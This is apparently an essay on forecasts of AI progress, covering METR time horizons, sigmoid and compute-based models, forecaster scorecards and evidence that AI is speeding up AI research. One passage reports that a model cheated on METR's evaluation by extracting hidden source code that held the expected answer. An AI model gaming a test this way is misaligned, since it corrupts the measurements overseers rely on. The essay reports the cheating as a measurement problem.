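The usual explanation is reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that a little reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their mistakes, and so to use far more computation on each problem. He identified the right cause, but he counted it among the gains that would keep progress going at its existing pace, and the trend may already have been getting steeper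 when he wrote. There is no well-known forecast from before 2024 that the growth rate of AI capabilities would roughly double. Nobody could have made one in METR's units, which didn't exist yet.

Some forecasters expected too much from reasoning models after they arrived. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reviewed arguments for very fast progress that year that he had found fairly compelling. By those arguments, the 50% horizon might have reached 8 hours by August 2025 if companies greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and got their largest training runs to work. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. A model passed 8 hours within the next six months, so the forecast was right about the direction of progress but too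 early.

### The wall of late 2024

Two months after o1-preview came out, many people in the industry thought progress was stalling. The Information reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had plateaued. Commentators turned this into the claim that AI had "hit a wall."

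That claim was a false alarm as a forecast about what AI can do, because the horizon grew faster in the following year than in the years before. Sutskever's own statement was narrower, and he also said that what mattered now was finding the right thing to scale. Someone could have accepted his view of pre-training and still expected reasoning models to improve quickly.

The forecast that pre-training would plateau is harder to score. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to a muted reception, and Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had not produced a great leap. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counts pre-training among four sources of progress that were all still working in October 2026. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its autumn 2026 model, also gives pre-training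 part of the credit, though nobody outside the companies can separate pre-training's contribution from that of the other sources.

### A sigmoid fit in February 2026

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) made the most precise prediction of a slowdown. It fitted a sigmoid to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, released in November 2025. The curve's turning point, where it reaches half its ceiling, was 6 June 2025. On this fit, the best models were already more than halfway to the highest horizon they would ever reach.

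The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but it can be estimated from the horizon in early June 2025, which was between o3's 92 minutes and Grok 4's 110. If the horizon was about 103 minutes and that was half the ceiling, the ceiling was about 3.4 hours.

They also proposed a more causal model, in which a reasoning model's ability is the product of two parts:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

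Base ability comes from pre-training and related work, and reasoning ability comes from the newer training. Each follows its own sigmoid over time, weighted by γ₁ and γ₂ respectively. The fitted turning points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The fit implies that base ability had been levelling off since about the time of the talk about a wall, that gains in reasoning had hidden this, and that reasoning would soon level off too.

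Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about a simplified version, a product of k sigmoids with evenly spaced turning points. Well before the first turning point, each component adds one unit to the growth rate, so the total rate is k units. The rate drops by about one unit each time a component passes its turning point, and it reaches zero after the last. Growth can look roughly exponential for a long time if the turning points are spread out, but it continues only if new breakthroughs keep adding components.

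They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own", and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and their model had more parameters than METR's. They also said that the decision to multiply the two parts needed much more work to justify. But their conclusion describes the growth as "not exponential" and as plateauing or possibly linear, and they gave dates, so the forecast can be scored.

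### Fitting hours instead of log hours

METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. Ge and colleagues fit a single sigmoid by minimizing the squared error in the horizon itself, and this choice matters a lot.

Suppose a curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of 8 minutes when the measured value is 4, and gives GPT-5 a horizon that is 10% too high. The errors are 4 minutes and about 14 minutes, or 16 and nearly 190 when squared. The 10% error for GPT-5 therefore adds about twelve times as much to the total squared error as the factor-of-two error for GPT-4. If the curve is scored on the logarithms of the horizons instead, the GPT-4 error adds about fifty times as much as the GPT-5 error.

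Models from before late 2024 had horizons of minutes or seconds, so they hardly affect a curve fitted in hours. In practice, Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid with three adjustable parameters to about seven models released over 14 months. Those models happened to lie close to a straight line in hours, which resembles the middle of a sigmoid. The sigmoid's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential, but METR hadn't tried to minimize errors in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison wasn't fair.

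Logarithms suit this question better because the uncertainty in a horizon is roughly proportional to its size, and "exponential" is a claim about percentage growth. A sigmoid's percentage growth falls from the start, so no single sigmoid can reproduce a trend whose doubling time shortened from seven months to four. The two-part model can, because adding reasoning makes growth speed up again.

The next table starts from GPT-5's horizon and compares simple extrapolations with the sigmoid's ceiling.

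| 50% horizon, hours | February 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid of Ge and colleagues, ceiling | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Doubling every seven months | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Doubling every four months | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| METR's measurement | About 12 | At least 16 |

All three forecasts were too low, and the sigmoid was the furthest off. METR's change of task set exaggerates the growth somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the results above the sigmoid's ceiling of 3.4 hours. METR had already published a result above that ceiling in December 2025, when it added Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly 5 hours, but the 15 models in the fit did not include it. Claude Opus 4.6 came out within a day or so of the paper.

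The two-part model needs a separate score because its projection stayed close to METR's old trend until about July 2026. After the model's turning point in June 2026, its reasoning part could at most double. The evidence since then is mostly against the model. In November, METR reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

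There is also evidence that base ability did not level off in 2024. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures the length of tasks a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. The same researchers had extrapolated from data covering 2019 to April 2026 and predicted that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, released a few months later, was probably already at 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra got nearly everything right, but if it is even approximately correct, base ability was still growing quickly and extrapolation had again underestimated its growth.

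### The limit on reinforcement learning

*METR Time Horizons* gives a better causal argument for a slowdown. Companies at first used a tiny share of their training compute for reinforcement learning, so they could increase reinforcement learning compute much faster than total training compute. That difference in growth couldn't last, because the share can't exceed 100%.

Suppose a company starts with 1% of its compute in reinforcement learning, then increases that share tenfold a year while its total compute grows fourfold a year. Compute for reinforcement learning then grows 40-fold a year. After two years the share reaches 100%, and growth has to fall to fourfold a year. Growth hit the same kind of limit with the printing press in the first section, once its sheets were full.

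The essay's best guess was that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, with horizons again doubling every seven months. Even then, two years of the faster pace would have left models with horizons about ten times longer than on the old trend. The essay said this forecast could be wrong mainly if AI models became useful enough to speed up AI research.

Todd reports that the 80% horizon reached 3 hours in April 2026, up from 25 minutes for GPT-5 eight months earlier, which is a doubling every 2.8 months. This contradicted some commenters who had argued a few months before that the slowdown had already begun, because the 80% horizon had returned to a gentler slope after o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 was on that line too.

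By December 2026 the general slowdown hadn't come either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). If so, the essay described a real limit, but the exception it named mattered more.

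This evidence is weaker than it sounds. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The forecast has been wrong about 2026 so far, but it also covers 2027 and could still be right about the cause.

### Lindy's law and the 22% chance

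Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the paper by Ge and colleagues as its main example of a plateau predicted too soon. Alexander argues that if people who predict AI will level off claim to understand the process, they should present a model of it, with figures for factors such as data centre construction and better algorithms, and explain where existing models go wrong. If they treat AI as a black box, he says they should use Lindy's law and expect the trend to continue for about as long as it already has.

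He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes the trend seven years old. The chance that it ends within the next two years is then

2 / (7 + 2) = 22%.

The two-part model of Ge and colleagues falls between his two options. They name causes, but infer the limits on those causes from the bend in the curve rather than from a separate measurement. Agarwal and colleagues, by contrast, knew how many gate delays an addition takes before they forecast clock speeds. Ge and colleagues accepted this limitation and left it to people who know the field to judge whether another breakthrough was coming.

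Lindy's law also has problems, one of which is that its forecast depends on the start date. Counting from 2017, when Alexander says the dramatic improvement began, gives an 18% chance that the trend will change within two years. But his own statement of the rule counts from the trend's last change, and METR's trend changed speed in 2024, which raises the chance to 50%. Both are legitimate uses of the rule, and they would lead to quite different plans.

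The rule also doesn't indicate whether a break will be upward or downward. AI's last break was upward, so a 50% chance of a change is not a 50% chance of a plateau. The rule assumes that people observe a trend at a random time, which is doubtful because they tend to ask whether a trend can continue when it has become expensive or alarming. The 22% depends on the Pareto probability distribution, and Alexander says he doesn't know what that would mean for AI.

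An alternative base rate comes from the stalled technology trends that AI Impacts collected, which had one plateau for every 26 years of progress. That gives about a 7% chance of a plateau within two years, but it ignores everything specific to AI, including how quickly its costs are rising. Alexander recommends Lindy's law only for people who know nothing about the process, and hardly anyone who forecasts AI knows that little. The law is probably most useful as a check on confidence. Someone who is sure of a plateau within a year needs a reason strong enough to overcome the law's starting estimate of about one in eight.

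### How the forecasters did

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. He concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress than actually occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public were the furthest off. AI experts did better. The heads of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and what they said would take six months usually took six to 18 months.

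| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
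| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

On the first two questions, Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel. He gives two reasons why he forecast progress that was too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When a score is low, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a score that has just left zero can rise very fast.

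Given the first reason, these misses are probably not independent. They come largely from one upward break that forecasters didn't expect to last, much as the International Energy Agency's flat solar scenarios came from one assumption about policy. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasters did better in another survey. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. The median forecasts were also about right on a test of AI research engineering, but 13 points too low on computer use and 20 points too low on cybersecurity. These forecasters expected a higher FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 than Todd later expected for the end of 2026. They had just seen o3 raise the score from 2% to 24%,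 and they accepted that result as real.

The mathematics forecasts fit an argument in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025). Erdil argued that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks AI can already do to some degree, but that there is no trend to extend for tasks it can't do at all, and that people who judge AI by its present abilities will underestimate it. As an example, he reprinted a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do that included neither programming nor mathematics.

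### The Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026

Models now max out single tests within a year or two, so Epoch AI's index combines many tests. It estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty for each test, all together from the results. When models max out one test, harder ones can still measure their progress, and results from models that took both put the tests on the same scale. However, the scores have no natural unit, so a manager can't interpret a score of 170 the way they could a 12-hour horizon.

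Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by GPT-6 Astra. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points is about four months of progress at the usual rate. The new score was above the trend, but one high score doesn't show that the trend broke. The scores are also inexact. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave Astra's score as 166 rather than 169, probably because Epoch re-estimates the whole index as results come in. A single score can also hide differences between skills. Lee reports that Astra scored 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where the older Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167.

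For scoring the predicted slowdowns, the direction is clear enough. Nothing in the index had flattened by November 2026.

A rising index doesn't show that the models can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level at the top of the index, but Fable scored 17 points higher than Astra on Epoch's tasks.

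### When a test runs out

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything on it right, and this can make steady progress look like a plateau. Suppose a model's log-odds of answering correctly, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by one every four months. Starting from 12%, its score would rise to 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and then 98%. The gain per step would fall from 23 points to 3, although the model was improving at the same rate throughout. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench, which leaves those scores almost no room to rise.

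Saturation can also hide a real break. The interval for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours, spans 2.7 doublings, or almost 11 months of growth at four months per doubling. This measurement couldn't have revealed whether progress had stopped for half a year or doubled in speed. Some analysts respond by excluding such measurements. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends METR's trend to tasks that take a person a year, but follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, so its fit would not show a bend that began at 20 hours.

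The limit can also make successful forecasts look more accurate than they were. On 7 April 2026, before METR had tested Mythos, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a horizon of 16 hours from the model's scores on other tests. METR then reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. This is a good result, but METR's tasks might not have distinguished a 16-hour horizon from a 40-hour one.

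METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs, so a change in how often models cheat, or in how often METR catches them, could look like a change in the trend.

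Longer tasks are slow and expensive to make, because someone has to spend days or weeks on each one to find out how long it takes. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that call for judgement. The results were uneven. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

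These jobs are hard to score automatically, and reinforcement learning works best where scoring is easy, so METR's trend may describe only the kind of work that companies can most easily train AI to do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR horizons, estimated from index scores, with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies. The internal figures cover only a few months and measure messier work, so they don't contradict METR's results. But a forecaster who extends METR's trend to predict when AI will take over a company's research is predicting something METR didn't measure.

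## Causal models of AI progress and what they predict for 2027 to 2030

Unlike an extrapolation of METR's trend to 2030, a causal forecast has to start from what companies put into AI, which is chips, electricity, money, data and research effort, and estimate how long each can keep growing. Two groups of forecasters have built such models. One group expects progress to slow before 2030 if growth in compute slows, while the other expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027.

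### How fast the inputs are growing

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It grew roughly sixfold in 2023. In the year to mid-2026, the capacity to run AI agents grew faster than computing power, by 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch AI expects this pace to slow.

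Data centres' electricity use is growing much more slowly. The International Energy Agency projected in November 2026 that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. They used about 485 TWh in 2025, so the projection implies growth of 16% a year. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. The agency names slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as the main limits.

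If AI used a fifth of data centre electricity in 2025, its electricity use would grow by about 38% a year under the agency's projection. If chips also do 40% more work per unit of energy each year, compute could grow roughly 1.9-fold a year (1.38 × 1.4). Chip sales are growing faster than that, so on these assumptions power would become the main limit on compute growth. But the projection, much like the agency's solar scenarios, assumes that governments keep to their stated policies, and companies that can't get a grid connection have a strong reason to build their own power stations.

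Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024) estimated the largest training run that each input would allow by 2030. Power would allow about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly ten thousand times as many as GPT-4 used. Chip production would allow 9 × 10²⁹, data 2 × 10³⁰, and the time that signals take to pass between chips 3 × 10³¹. These estimates had very wide ranges. The paper also cited plans for single sites of 1 to 5 gigawatts by 2030. By September 2026, the largest AI data centre in operation, Colossus 2, had an estimated 0.95 gigawatts for its computers, so the lower end of that range arrived almost four years early.

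Training data might run short before 2030, or it might not limit progress for years. Under DeepMind's 2022 rule, a company that quadruples its compute each year should double its training text each year. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and doubling that every year gives 960 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20,000 trillion tokens to be available by then, counting images, video and repeated use. That estimate doesn't cover the problems and scoring systems that reinforcement learning needs.

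The spending needed to increase compute depends on how much computing a dollar buys. If that rises by 40% a year, fourfold annual growth in compute requires spending to grow 2.9-fold a year. A company that spent $10 billion in 2026 would have to spend about $670 billion in 2030. So far revenue has kept up. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year in 2026. Growth that fast can't last long, because OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, and three more years of eightfold growth would bring them to over 40% of world output.

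| Input | Recent or projected growth per year | Nearest limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold | 2.5-fold | Chip packaging and memory |
| Data centre electricity | 16%, projected to 2030 | Grid connections and equipment |
| Revenue of leading AI companies | 4.7-fold in 2025 | Size of the economy |
| Text on the web | About 7%, projected to 2030 | The stock of unused text |
| Staff at OpenAI | 1.6-fold | Hiring |
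| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6-fold | Supply of chips |

These limits would slow growth rather than stop it on a known date, and companies can loosen most of them by paying more or ordering earlier. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI argued in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) that ordering earlier itself slows growth, because bigger data centres take longer to build and companies must commit money further ahead.

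### From compute to time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown in compute would do to METR's time horizon. Their model has two equations. The first is

Y = F(A · C)

where Y is the time horizon, C is the compute a company uses for training, and A is software efficiency, which measures how much capability better methods get from the same compute. A doubling of A is worth as much as a doubling of C. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how A improves:

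dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much running extra experiments helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments speed software progress up, and past progress slows it down by using up the easy ideas. The growth rate settles where the two effects balance. Writing g for a logarithmic growth rate, that happens when

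g_A = (λ/β) · g_E.

In the first equation, growth rates of factors add up, as with the printing press. Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when A · C rises by 1%. Then

g_Y = ε · (g_C + g_A).

If training compute and experimental compute both grow at the same rate g, the two results combine into

g_Y = ε · (1 + λ/β) · g.

The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If both growth rates are constant, ε must be constant too, and the horizon's growth rate is proportional to compute's.

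Their estimate of ε is 0.454, and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is 0.95, so the multiplier is 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.885. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows by 4^0.885, or 3.4-fold, and doubles every 6.8 months, which is almost exactly METR's original trend. If compute growth halves on a logarithmic scale, to twofold a year, the horizon grows 1.85-fold a year and doubles every 13.6 months. Going from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours would then take 3.8 years instead of 1.9, and going to a working year of 2,000 hours would take 7.9 years instead of 3.9, so the delay is greater for longer tasks.

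### The test on Llama and Qwen

If ε is constant, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, and the line should have the same slope for every family of models. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of public models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the Qwen models' horizons from other tests.

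A single slope, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and test, explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points. The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama 3.1 models on the same text, which left the largest with too little text for its size. Correcting for this with DeepMind's scaling formula raised the share of variation explained to 95%.

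A curve that bends slightly fits even better, at 97%. Under that curve, a slowdown in compute delays AI's ability to complete one-week tasks by seven years instead of two. The researchers call their evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families.

The test also covers only the first equation. It shows how the horizon rises with compute when methods stay the same, so it can't show whether compute is what improves the methods. The researchers estimate software progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval from about twofold to 37-fold.

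### What slower compute would delay

Whitfill and colleagues based their estimate of future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which The Information had published. Under these projections, compute grows at about its old rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The researchers assumed that compute would keep growing at its 2029 to 2030 rate after 2030.

Under that path, models reach a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 under simple extrapolation. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. It is longer because the 80% horizon starts shorter, so more of its growth falls in the slow years. The paper presents the scenario as mainly illustrative.

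One of the model's two starting facts has changed, because the horizon no longer doubles every seven months. A four-month doubling time means eightfold growth a year, which, with the multiplier of 0.885, would require compute for research and training to grow more than tenfold a year. Worldwide chip sales slowed during the same period. A single company's research compute can grow faster than world chip sales for a while, and the shift to reinforcement learning was probably a one-off gain that a long-run model would leave out. Still, the simplest version of proportionality has matched the data poorly since 2024.

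### The assumption that rules out feedback

The second equation has no term for researchers because Whitfill and colleagues assumed that experimental compute alone limits how fast software improves. In their model, ten times as many researchers, human or artificial, would make no difference. They acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without extra chips, and that the model holds only until such a process begins.

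In an appendix they let research labour L matter as well:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · (E^(1−α) · L^α)^λ

The main model sets α, labour's share in research, to 0. An estimate for OpenAI puts it at about 0.67. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing at its earlier rate of 1.6-fold a year while compute growth halves, the horizon's growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The researchers conclude that adding labour to the model changes little.

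That is right if L counts only people, but the same formula gives a very different answer if AI systems also count as research labour. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold, total research labour would have to grow 6.7-fold a year for the horizon to keep its old pace. Human hiring would contribute a factor of 1.6, so AI would have to contribute a factor of 4.2.

AI labour also depends on how good the AI is, which creates a loop. Hold compute and staff fixed, and suppose that research labour rises as A^φ. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

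A^(αλφ − β).

Each doubling of software efficiency takes longer than the last if the exponent is negative and less time if it is positive, in which case progress accelerates with no new chips. With the values above, the exponent changes sign at φ = 1.57, so for progress to accelerate, every doubling of software efficiency has to triple the useful research labour. If α is zero, no value of φ is large enough. The same equation can therefore imply that progress has to slow when compute growth slows, or that it could keep accelerating without more compute, depending on labour's share and how much labour AI supplies.

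### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, models a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. In the model, AI systems first take over coding, which lets a company run more experiments with the compute it has. They then get better at choosing which experiments to run, a skill the group calls research taste. Both changes speed up software progress, which further improves the AI systems. Compute still limits the number of experiments, but choosing better ones lets the company learn more from each.

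The group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates AI research during 2027. It replaced the underlying model in December 2025, and the new model forecasts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes much of that change to expecting less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated.

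The forecasts have moved earlier since then. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to 75%. They also expected growth in training compute and human staff to slow, which would slow progress before counting automation. They agree with Whitfill and colleagues on that point. In April, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automating coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

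The largest change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. From METR's figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, under even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was under 4%. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly one that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

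They reached these dates in several ways. They made simple extrapolations of four measures: research taste, staff reports on their own productivity, Anthropic's automation figures, and the speed-up per point on Epoch AI's index. These give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also kept only the simulated futures from their model that matched METR's estimate, and the median date in those was February 2027. Also requiring a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast slower.

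Keeping only the futures that match the right number is a reasonable way to update a model, but it relies on rare cases. An outcome with a modeled probability under 4% is also a reason to doubt the model's structure, and Lifland and colleagues list possible faults without settling on one. Under the definitions used here, the simple methods are trend extrapolation, mostly from a year or less of data. Like the battery forecast with its rising line for cobalt, this causal model depends on extending a few short trends.

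### Has AI started to speed up AI research?

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most direct evidence for the loop. Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gives 1.4. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

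The scores could also reflect one large jump followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit that pattern, with the jump at Claude Mythos. But he argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out, a claim few people outside the company can check.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) worked backwards from METR's estimate to calculate how much AI must be helping researchers. Suppose training compute and software each contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units and compute still contributes one, software must contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally in research, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up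 and AI's share in it, Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times the labour. Because ideas get harder to find, sustaining the faster pace for several months takes even more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold productivity gain, which fits surprisingly well, but people judge their own productivity badly. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Today's models are far better, so AI probably does make programmers faster now, but a self-reported 12-fold gain is still likely to be a large overestimate.

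Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the acceleration but disputes METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of it. METR had ruled out only training compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers become more productive also has a reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is under half. On this view, the loop exists but depends on a growing supply of chips, so slower growth in compute would weaken it.

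The evidence from Google DeepMind is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. The company attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, the kinds of cause Whitfill and colleagues would expect. But in an interview published on 29 November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported.

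The October report deserves more weight because it included measurements, while the interview contained a general judgement. Both could be true if AI helped with particular models without changing the overall rate. Google DeepMind and Anthropic could also be in different positions.

A company can automate most of its coding without speeding up its research much. Suppose a project takes three weeks of coding and seven weeks of waiting for experiments, reading results and deciding what to try next. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 7.3 weeks instead of ten. To double the pace, AI has to shorten the other seven weeks too, which is why research taste matters so much in the AI Futures Model.

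### Organisations as the limit

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that forecasts of this kind leave out the human and organisational change that will set the pace of AI's effects. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect people and organisations to change more slowly. A hospital or a ministry, for example, has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes before a better model changes its work.

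This forecast is about a different quantity, so it can be right whichever model of capability is right. The definition of AI that can do all white-collar work covers only what the AI could do, not how many employers would let it do that work. A forecaster could therefore expect such an AI in 2028 and small effects on employment in 2030 without contradiction.

The disagreement is sharper over what will happen inside AI companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Choosing research directions is open-ended, and it may take months to learn whether a choice was good. If the gap persists, AI's research taste will improve more slowly than its coding did, and the loop in the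 AI Futures Model will be weaker than predicted. However, AI companies face fewer of the usual obstacles to adoption, since they control their own procedures and have a strong reason to change them.

### What would tell the models apart by 2028

Time horizons alone are a weak test. OpenAI's projected compute grows quickly until about 2028, so fast progress in 2027 would fit both models. Comparing progress with compute at the same company, as the table does, is more useful. The ten-month figure uses the multiplier of 0.885 from the worked example.

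| Observation by the end of 2028 | If compute sets the pace | If AI research labour sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the horizon where research compute grows 2.5-fold a year | About 10 months | 4 months or less, and getting shorter |
| AI's multiplier on the pace of progress, estimated at 1.7 in November 2026 | Falls back towards 1 | Keeps rising |
| A company's compute growth halves | Progress slows by about half | Progress slows much less |
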